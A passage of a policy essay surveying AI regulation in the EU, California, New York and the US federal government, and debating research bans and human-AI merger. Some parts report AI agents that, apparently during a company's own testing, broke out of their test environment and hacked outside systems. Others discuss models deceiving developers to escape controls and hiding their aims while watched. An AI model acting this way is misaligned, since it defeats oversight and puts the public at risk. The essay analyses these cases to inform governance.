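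These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also evaluate models before release and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

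The act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the developer later sells the model in Europe, the Commission expects it to have managed the risks during training too. But the act largely does not cover a company that keeps a model inside an American laboratory and uses it to design the next one. The AI Office cannot order anyone to stop training. Its strongest threat is to close the European market, which matters a great deal to companies with customers there but hardly affects a military project.

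The EU is also short of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may help it learn of the next incident sooner.

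The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for certain "high-risk" systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, under amendments that Parliament adopted in June. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act overregulates these systems and that the delay only postpones the problem. The delay matters little for extinction risk, because the high-risk rules concern uses such as recruitment and medical devices.

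### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Ten thousand chips of the kind described earlier, running at full speed, would take about 116 days to perform that many operations. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

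Under SB 53, a company's published plan must address risks from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. However, the law does not let the state forbid a training run or a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely.

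New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and made the act similar to California's. The amended act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

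President Trump wants to override such laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 aims to pre-empt or penalise state rules that the administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Another firm, Morrison Foerster, explains that the Commerce Department lists state laws that conflict with the administration's lighter approach and refers them to a task force, which may challenge them in court. The order singled out a Colorado law as "onerous". The order also partly targets laws that force companies to disclose information, which is most of what SB 53 requires. It threatens the state laws but does not cancel them, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

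### The federal government

#### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarises as an effort to promote innovation, reduce burdensome regulation and protect information systems against attack. It called for a voluntary clearinghouse where companies could share information about software flaws, and for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would examine frontier models before release. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order without statutory authority. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

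Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to comply. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that the government never published the order.

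The block eased in stages. In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that there were enough safeguards to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) recounts, and Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after access was cut off.

The legal basis for the licence requirement was doubtful. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. But a customer who asks Claude a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, so it is hard to say what Anthropic would have exported. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government could have controlled particular outputs but instead required a licence for the models themselves.

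This episode is the best evidence so far that a government can enforce a licence against a leading company, since two frontier models came off the market almost at once. It gives little reason to think the government knows how to run a licensing system, because nobody had published a standard for Anthropic to meet. Later that month the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who complained that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system". Supporters of licensing can accept these criticisms and argue for a proper statute.

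#### The August framework

The administration finished its framework for testing models in early August. Under the framework, the government asks makers of closed American models to submit them for testing before release if the models show state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks, according to Ramkumar's (2026) *Wall Street Journal* report, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The government can have a model for up to 30 days. American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt.

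That exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but no company can recall an open model. The trigger is also too narrow to address extinction risk, since a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would escape review.

Companies may not be free to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and executives told the *Journal* that skipping the review would be risky. That seems right after what happened to Anthropic. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes the result as licensing in practice. He points out that because the government had not released the framework, outsiders could not tell which models it covered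 or whether a company might share a model with a foreign government.

A secret standard makes it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike. It may also be open to challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build the amendment's protections into any system that licenses them.

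#### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and mentions future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the accord was only "a start".

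The companies and the federal AI task force first set deadlines for the accord on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

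The accord is weak, but it deals with something the August framework leaves out. Its controls are supposed to monitor alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the July break-in, which happened during a company's own testing. A review before release would have come too late to prevent it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force also told laboratories in October to report incidents. If the companies do what they signed up to, the government will know more about what happens inside them than it did in the summer.

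### Liability

California also sued OpenAI over the July break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Whether the attack was foreseeable may depend on what OpenAI's managers knew. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If California can prove that, its case becomes much stronger.

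Lawsuits do not depend on a compute threshold, and they can address conduct in a laboratory as easily as a product on sale. They can also follow an accident that killed nobody, so liability may push companies to be careful before a disaster. But this incentive is weaker than it should be, because damages normally depend on the harm done, and a break-in at one company costs far less than the catastrophe it may have been a warning of. Courts are also slow, and judges have to decide which safeguards are adequate without an agreed standard, which licensing could supply.

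### What the rules cover

| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement | Research and internal use | Power to stop a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or the Commission's decision | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Largely exempt unless the model goes on the European market | None, but the EU can bar the model from sale |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports | Covered by the plan and by risk summaries | None |
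| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | Covered by the plan | None |
| Federal testing framework | Closed US model with leading hacking ability | Voluntary testing before release | Apparently not covered | None |
| Export controls, as applied to Anthropic | Order from the Commerce Department | Licence for access by foreigners | Covered foreign staff | None directly |
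| White House accord | Company's signature | Safety team, auditor, controls, board review | Covered by internal controls | None outside the company |
| Liability | Harm and a lawsuit | Compensation or a court order | Covered | Only if a court orders it |

Nobody in the United States or the EU needs a government's permission to train a frontier model. The rules in force mostly cover disclosure and release. That suits the danger of misuse, since criminals need access to a model before they can misuse it, but loss of control could begin earlier, while a company is still training or testing a system. Hardly any of the current rules license research, so their results are weak evidence for or against licensing it. The Sanders-Casar bill would license research through charters.

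### Whether supervisors can test for safety

An aircraft inspector's certificate can be trusted because engineers understand fairly well why aircraft crash. Nobody understands AI failures that well. If researchers cannot inspect a model's motives, as Barnett and Scher argue, officials cannot certify them. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that an AGI with the wrong goals could pretend to behave well while people were watching, and might conceal its aims far better than a human could. A licence would then do harm by leading the public to trust a system that had only passed its tests.

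Supervisors can still check many useful things without understanding an AI's motives. They can test whether a model can break into computers or help design a pathogen. They can also check whether a company has isolated its test environment and whether managers act on warnings from staff. An inspector who found the gaps in OpenAI's test environment might have prevented the July break-in. These checks need more than 36 people, but governments can hire more.

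The other part concerns the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and the regulator can refuse it without showing that it is dangerous. If AI law worked the same way, a regulator asked to license a superintelligence today would have to refuse, because no developer could yet show that it was safe enough. For now, then, a licensing system that applied this rule faithfully would have the same result for superintelligence as Barnett and Scher's halt.

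The regulator might find it hard to refuse licenses. It would face repeated applications from some of the richest companies in the world, while politicians worried about China and patients waited for new medicines. The federal government blocked two models in June and restored them in under three weeks. Perhaps the safeguards had improved, but without a published standard outsiders cannot tell. The objection therefore succeeds against any licensing law that lets officials set the standard of proof, but it is much weaker against a law that requires them to refuse unless the developer has shown that people could keep control. For AI that people can still contain and correct, licensing looks like a good way to reduce accidents, even with imperfect tests.

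### Whether large companies would capture the regulator

Regulators often end up serving the industries they regulate, which economists call capture. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and a costly licence keeps smaller rivals out. Large companies also have the experts the regulator needs, so they tend to help write the rules. Hughes saw this in food safety, where campaigners complained that the body setting international standards consulted companies far more than public health advocates.

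AI already shows signs of it. The leading companies praised the June order, and the accord leaves them to police themselves and hire their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient with clients they want to keep.

Thresholds protect small competitors fairly well. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and people familiar with the August framework expected it to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A start-up that trains modest models has little to fear from either. But if the thresholds stay where they are, cheaper training and rising computing budgets will push more companies over them.

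Weak rules are the more serious problem, and the record is bad. New York dropped its ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, and the accord has no legal force. Lobbying may not explain all of this. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that some interest groups would gain from slowing AGI and others from speeding it up, so the result is hard to predict. Hughes relies on unions, campaigners and independent advisers to keep agencies honest, but he notes that Congress dismantled its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

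If AI companies can influence their regulator, there is a stronger case for taking some decisions away from them than for abolishing regulation, which would leave them free to do as they like. The government could choose the auditors, charge the companies for the audits and publish the findings.

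## The case against restricting AI research

Opponents of restriction would let companies and universities develop more capable AI without asking a government first. Ordinary law would still apply, so a company whose product hurt someone could lose a lawsuit. Many of them take the danger seriously but think restrictions would leave it in place or make it worse, and that people would give up a great deal in the attempt.

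### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Bill Joy that the new technologies could be terribly dangerous, and had often defended him against critics who thought his scenarios far-fetched, but he objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, the field Joy most wanted to stop, as if it were a single project, because it resulted from engineers everywhere making things smaller for many different reasons. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that such progress consists of "hundreds of small steps forward, each benign in itself". To prevent the final result, legislators would have to forbid steps that looked harmless and were useful on their own.

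Much AI research fits this description. A method that trains models with less compute helps a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one. But a frontier training run is a single large project, which a law could forbid without restricting the small steps. So Kurzweil's point is a stronger argument against banning kinds of research than against capping compute. The small steps gradually make a cap less effective, though, which is why Barnett would restrict some of them too.

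Kurzweil did support some limits on technology. Under what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, engineers would give up a particular dangerous design and keep the rest of the field. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had proposed that nobody build machines able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, suggested a "broadcast architecture", in which a machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. Kurzweil also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

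This brings Kurzweil closer to today's advocates of a ban than to Joy's other critics. Aguirre's main target is AI systems that design their own successors. That is also a particular dangerous design, and someone could accept Kurzweil's whole reply to Joy and still want to forbid it.

Kurzweil relied mostly on defensive technology for protection, and he cited computer viruses as evidence that it could work. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would destroy computer networks. Programmers wrote defences, and he estimated that the damage came to much less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. Kurzweil pointed out that the industry had almost no regulation, and he attributed this success to the wide availability of the necessary knowledge. He expected people to respond far more vigorously to anything deadlier.

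Perhaps they would, but programmers learned to stop computer viruses by dealing with many of them. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no second chance to learn. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, one critic of the 2005 book also accused Kurzweil of inconsistency. Kurzweil had joined Joy in opposing publication of the 1918 influenza genome, and the critic thought AI was more dangerous than any virus and wanted similar controls on it.

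### Society as a brake

Joy and Kurzweil both forecast the future mainly by extending technical trends. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, call this tunnel vision. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that families would soon heat their homes and run their cars on uranium. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Cost, technical trouble, protest and regulation had all hindered construction.

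Genetically modified crops, which seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, ran into similar trouble. Within a few years, European campaigners put up legal and political obstacles, protesters in India attacked seed companies, and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Another company, Aventis, earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid conclude that society shapes a technology long before any disaster, and that Joy overlooked these social restraints because he considered only the technology itself.

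This is a good reply to fatalism but a poor argument for leaving AI alone, because regulators and protesters were among those who slowed technology down. Brown and Duguid wanted new institutions, comparable to those governments created for nuclear power. They opposed panic more than regulation, because they feared that an exaggerated threat from technology could make civil liberties look like a luxury. Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would grow 256-fold by 2000 (it grew about sixfold) had helped to justify Britain's harsh Poor Laws.

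They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning ability of a five-year-old, and cited a conference where experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero. That confidence has proved misplaced, as AI systems now do part of the research at leading laboratories. Society may still slow AI down as it slowed nuclear power, but it has much less time to do so.

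### Surveillance and underground research

The philosopher Max More thought Joy's plan would end in tyranny. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value, so somebody would have to force them. He wrote that coercion "moves the idea from utopian fantasy to frightening dystopia". Kurzweil told Congress that stopping nanotechnology would mean stopping nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could do.

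For now, policing frontier AI would take far less surveillance than either man feared. A government would have to watch chip factories, large data centres and their biggest customers, but could leave ordinary people's computers alone. This would change as training became more efficient. A dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 40 in five years at the slowest rate Barnett cites, or three in two years at the fastest. Officials looking for 40 chips would have to search universities and ordinary businesses.

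Governments could slow gains in training efficiency by restricting research into it, but they would then have to monitor what scientists study and publish, which is close to what More feared. The surveillance objection is therefore fairly weak against a pause of a year or two but strong against a ban meant to last decades.

Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would push research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. But a secret AI laboratory would probably work more slowly than a legal one, because it couldn't advertise for staff, sell its products or buy chips openly. Terrorists would probably struggle to hide 10,000 chips and the power supply to run them.

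A government could hide them, though, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and Kurzweil was surely right that the people who carried on would tend to be less careful than those who stopped. They would also keep their accidents secret. Outsiders learned a good deal from the July break-in at Hugging Face because investigators published an account of it, but nobody would publish one about a secret project.

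### Letting the careful lead

A ban that only some people obeyed could be worse than no ban. Max More feared that it would mean "disarming the responsible" and leaving powerful technology to people full of hatred and ambition. He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster, so that they could defend themselves.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made a legal argument against restricting AI research. He reasoned that because armies depend on computing, no state is likely to give up AI research alone, and that if the United States did, hostile states would have even more reason to pursue it. An international agreement would require verification, and he thought international institutions could not reliably do this even for nuclear weapons, which require large facilities and a few known technologies. He considered AI harder to monitor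 because it had many possible routes and a researcher could work on it "in a garage".

Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous work. McGinnis expected many to refuse because they didn't share Joy's fears, and others to give in to governments or to high pay in industry. Even those who meant to keep the oath would struggle, because nobody can tell in advance which discovery will matter. He concluded that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth".

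His alternative was for the United States to stay ahead and fund "friendly" AI, which will not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included safeguards, much as the National Institutes of Health awards grants for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. If friendly AI kept its lead in computing power, people could use it to guard against other AI. He added in a later Law & Liberty essay, *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that malevolent AI was more likely to come from less free societies, where researchers face less criticism. He wanted to offer permanent residence to foreigners with doctorates, after a security check.

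McGinnis was wrong that advanced AI could be built in a garage, since frontier models need huge data centres. His comparison with nuclear weapons no longer shows that AI is harder to monitor.

He was also too optimistic about friendly AI. He thought the main danger was a machine indifferent to human welfare, and that programmers could fix this fairly easily by making the machine weigh human values. Sixteen years later, nobody can reliably do this. His case depends on solving this problem, because a lead helps only if the leading country knows how to make AI safe. Otherwise, a careful country that reaches superintelligence first may lose control of it just as a careless one would.

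#### The dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China, and he did not ask any company to slow down alone.

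President Trump rejected the idea the next day because "whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be some guardrails, but suggested that winning would itself help deal with the risks (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In June, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had said that America was six to nine months ahead of China and warned that too much regulation could lose that lead (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026).

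If that estimate is right, the United States could pause for at most nine months before China caught up, assuming China kept its pace. That is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone, but not to one that China joins, which is closer to what Amodei wanted. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position, though what Xi would agree to in a treaty is a separate question.

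Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, while Trump asked why any industry would want rules that would bankrupt it. They can't both be right about the same rules. Garekar also quotes Sacks telling the companies to slow down by themselves if they were frightened, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Yet Sacks doesn't want the United States to slow down by itself, because a rival would overtake it. He could correctly reply that the country loses nothing if Anthropic slows down, because another American company takes the lead, but in that case Anthropic's caution has hardly reduced the danger.

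In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) makes a better case for keeping the lead. He points out that safety takes money and time, so a company can monitor its training more closely, or wait when something looks risky, only if it is well ahead of its competitors. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent.) He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years.

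Decker is probably right that a company with no lead can't be very cautious. But a company with a lead doesn't have to use it to improve safety. OpenAI was among the leaders in July and still failed to contain its agents. Decker's argument would fit quite well with a law requiring the leaders to spend more on monitoring, provided that the companies behind them had to do the same.

### What people would lose

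Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same technology. He wrote that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live with nuclear weapons, but that hardly anyone today would go back to their short, disease-filled lives. He also thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for any country in a competitive world. Castro made much the same argument against the Sanders-Casar bill in September.

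McGinnis also argues that governments have to judge new technologies quickly, and that AI could help them see the dangers in biotechnology or predict natural disasters. If so, slowing AI would increase some other risks.

How much patients would lose depends on what the law forbids. Joy would have given up whole fields of research. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using current AI, so patients would lose only what more powerful systems could have added. That might still be an enormous loss, but people who expect superintelligence to transform medicine also expect it to be very powerful, and others fear it because of that power.

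More goes further than Kurzweil. He calls ageing and death a "serial extinction" that kills people one by one, and he considers survival alone an inadequate goal. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of surviving, he would not necessarily choose it. Most people would probably refuse to accept that added risk of extinction, especially on behalf of their children.

Others fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's recent progress depends heavily on growing investment. A pause would frighten investors, the post argues, and their money would be hard to win back, leaving the field with only gradual improvements in chips. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The worry about a permanent pause is reasonable,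 though AI funding has collapsed and recovered before.

### Rules written too early

McGinnis argued in 2010 that the government did not know enough to list the requirements for friendly AI, or even to describe it well enough to offer a prize for it. A law would therefore require researchers to follow someone's guess. Rules can also slow work on defences. Kurzweil complained that researchers developing protection against engineered viruses had to follow medical regulations that a bioterrorist could ignore. He also thought that regulators overreacted to visible harm, since a single death in a gene therapy trial could halt the whole field, while the deaths of patients waiting for the therapy carried little political weight.

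The debate over Joy's essay is good evidence that laws on research rest on guesses about where the danger lies. In 2000 its participants worried at least as much about self-copying nanomachines as about AI, and More remarked that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. A law written that year might well have concentrated on nanotechnology. A law written in 2010 on McGinnis's assumptions would have policed colleges and garages and might have overlooked data centres. Today's legislators are also guessing when they choose a threshold of 10^25 operations or treat hacking ability as the main warning sign.

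Still, legislators can give a law an expiry date or let a regulator move the threshold. A mistaken rule can be expensive, but legislators can repeal it, whereas extinction would be permanent. The risk of guessing wrong is therefore a much better reason to make rules easy to change than to have none.

Some economists suspect that the fear of AI is mistaken. Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that these people have mostly advised betting on AI, for example by buying shares in the chip designer Nvidia, because they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes deadly. Stock prices are also a poor test of extinction risk, because no investor would survive to profit from predicting extinction correctly.

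### Whether a ban can be both futile and costly

Opponents of restriction often claim both that a ban could not work and that it would do great harm. McGinnis calls prohibitions "certain to be ineffective", and More puts the chance that global relinquishment would succeed at practically zero. But a ban that could not slow AI at all could not delay any cures either, and a pause that brought investment to a halt, as wolajacy fears, would not be futile.

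It is fair to argue that a ban would be bad if it failed and also bad if it worked, as long as nobody adds the two sets of costs together. Let *p* be the chance that nearly everyone obeys the ban. If they do, the world avoids a danger worth *R* and pays a cost *C* in lost benefits and liberties. If they don't, the ban does harm *H*, mainly by holding back the careful. The ban is worth having if

*p*(*R* − *C*) > (1 − *p*)*H*.

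If *p* is one in four, *R* − *C* must be more than three times *H*. Someone who thinks *p* is near zero can count all of *H* but almost none of *C*.

More and Kurzweil argue more convincingly that a ban most people obeyed could stop most of the benefits and leave much of the danger in place. People get new medicines from companies that run trials, publish results and sell openly, and those companies would obey the law. A secret laboratory could do little of this, but it could still lose control of a model. Kurzweil warned Congress that driving research underground would interfere with the benefits "while actually making the dangers worse".

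This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the people who ignored the ban could reach superintelligence without everyone else's help. Small groups could not do so soon because they couldn't get enough chips, but a large state might, most obviously China. The answer is therefore a strong objection to a long ban that the United States imposes only on itself, but a much weaker one if China also keeps the ban.

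## The case for merging with AI

Many opponents of restriction believe that nobody can stop others from building superintelligence. If they are right, people could try to become part of it. Supporters of merger share Bill Joy's fear that machines will outgrow people. They think merging may be the only way to preserve humanity, although Joy thought it would be another way to lose it.

### Altman's argument

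Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of this case in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He argued roughly as follows.

1. The merger has already begun. Phones tell people what to do, and social media feeds determine how they feel. People improve the algorithms, and the algorithms change people.
2. Probably nobody can stop this, because any scientific advance that the laws of physics allow happens eventually.
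3. So unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI more capable than they are.
4. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, since only one of them can.
5. It would therefore be better for people and machines to form one team, whose members all care about each other's welfare.

Altman thought merging with AI was probably the "best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. He left the form of the merger open. People might put electrodes in their brains or all become very close friends with a chatbot.

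The argument's first step uses "merge" in a much weaker sense than its last. Altman wrote that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist it. That is deep dependence, but being unable to put down a phone hardly gives someone the same goals as the company that designed the feed.

The last step has a bigger problem. Hudson (2017) pointed out in *We're not in the merge* that Altman assumes the machines will want to bring people with them. If developers knew how to make a superintelligence want that, they would have solved most of the alignment problem, and people would be fairly safe without merging. Otherwise, connecting a person's brain to a superintelligence would give a dangerous system more access to that person.

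A supporter could answer that an AI built as an extension of a person, like an artificial limb, would have no separate goals. Even if that is true, merger would protect people only if every powerful AI were built that way, because one developer who made an independent superintelligence would bring back the conflict between two species. Something would therefore still have to limit independent AI. Altman called for worldwide coordination at the end of his post, which is in some tension with his claim that the process probably can't be stopped.

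He has since softened his language. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him telling *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, and writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them.

### Kurzweil, Musk and Ball

Ray Kurzweil predicted a merger long before Altman did. According to Forbes (2009), he expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2029, while others thought it would take another 40 to 100 years. In an interview with Qualcomm (2012), he said that by 2045 technology would change so fast that people would need to enhance their own intelligence with AI to follow it. He predicted that the non-biological part of human intelligence would then be a billion times greater than the biological part.

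He based such forecasts on the growth of computing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he calculated that computer speed at a fixed price had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Doubling every year makes computers a billion times faster for the same price in 30 years.

The 2029 date looked bold in 2009 and looks reasonable now. But trends in computing are very weak evidence of how soon doctors could safely put machines throughout a brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Kurzweil's route as starting with brain-computer interfaces, continuing with tiny robots inside the brain, and ending with uploading, but only the interfaces exist so far.

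Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016. He has said that its long-term purpose is a symbiosis with AI that would keep people from being left behind. In his view, phones and computers already make people partly machine, and the main obstacle is how slowly people type on them. In 2019 he predicted that computers would soon leave people "far surpassed in every single way", according to the Daily Maverick. If that prediction is right, it is hard to see what the human half of a merger would contribute.

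Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made a more modest case in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional. He compared AI to writing, which let people examine their own thoughts and follow longer chains of reasoning. He expected everyone to have an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one, and he wondered how people would keep control of the world. Hard limits on AI would require governments to police the spread of software by force anywhere on Earth, or to control or destroy the world's AI data centres. He thought that enhancing human brains was probably the only way to keep up.

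The merger Ball described might not require surgery. Researchers at Meta had used magnetic recordings of brain activity to guess which objects people were picturing, and others had used brain scans to decode language that people thought but never spoke. Ball imagined earphones that read brain signals and an AI that could write the essay a person had in mind. Better software alone might even be enough. He admitted he had no idea whether any of this would let people keep pace with AI.

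This is easier to believe than Altman's version, because Ball mainly wants to help people cope with a flood of information and invention, and a headset could plausibly do that. It would not help much against a superintelligence that was trying to get rid of its makers, but Ball doesn't really claim that it would.

He thinks merging is a personal decision and is very sceptical of regulating it. He worries most that people may be unable to refuse, since those who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". In the long run, he expects government will have to protect people who opt out.

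### People who would accept replacement

Supporters of merger want humans to survive, at least in some form. Others think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace people altogether. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent robots humanity's "mind children" and was content for them to inherit the future.

Moravec did not want robots to kill the humans who made them, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he recommended laws to make robots safe and obedient, and taxes to support humans, whom more efficient robots would otherwise drive to extinction. He expected those measures to help humanity survive for a long time.

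Torres quotes an account in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and says that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. In this account, Page expects the best kinds of intelligence to win a competition for resources. The philosopher Eric Dietrich has argued that human extinction would not matter if the machines kept only humanity's good qualities, since people do so much harm to one another and to other species.

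A parent can accept being outlived because the child has a life worth living. Page's view depends on the machines also having lives worth living, but nobody knows whether they would be conscious. Even if they were, billions of living people would be harmed without their consent.

Torres sees little difference between the two camps. Torres argues that merger would also end humanity, because uploaded people would be so unlike biological humans that they would form a new species, and the rich would keep the technology for themselves while everyone else became obsolete. The worry about access is serious, because a merger that saved only a few thousand billionaires would be a poor answer to extinction risk. But Torres is unfair to say that, by Altman's own account, his best case is people being enslaved and eliminated. Altman cares whether people survive, and he presented merger as the way to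 avoid such a conflict, though he may be wrong that it would work.

### What brain-computer interfaces can do

In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance describes the operation in *The Merge*, a *Life* magazine article with the same title as Altman's post. A surgeon removed a circle of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads containing electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons. When Arbaugh thinks about moving a cursor, software interprets the signals and moves it.

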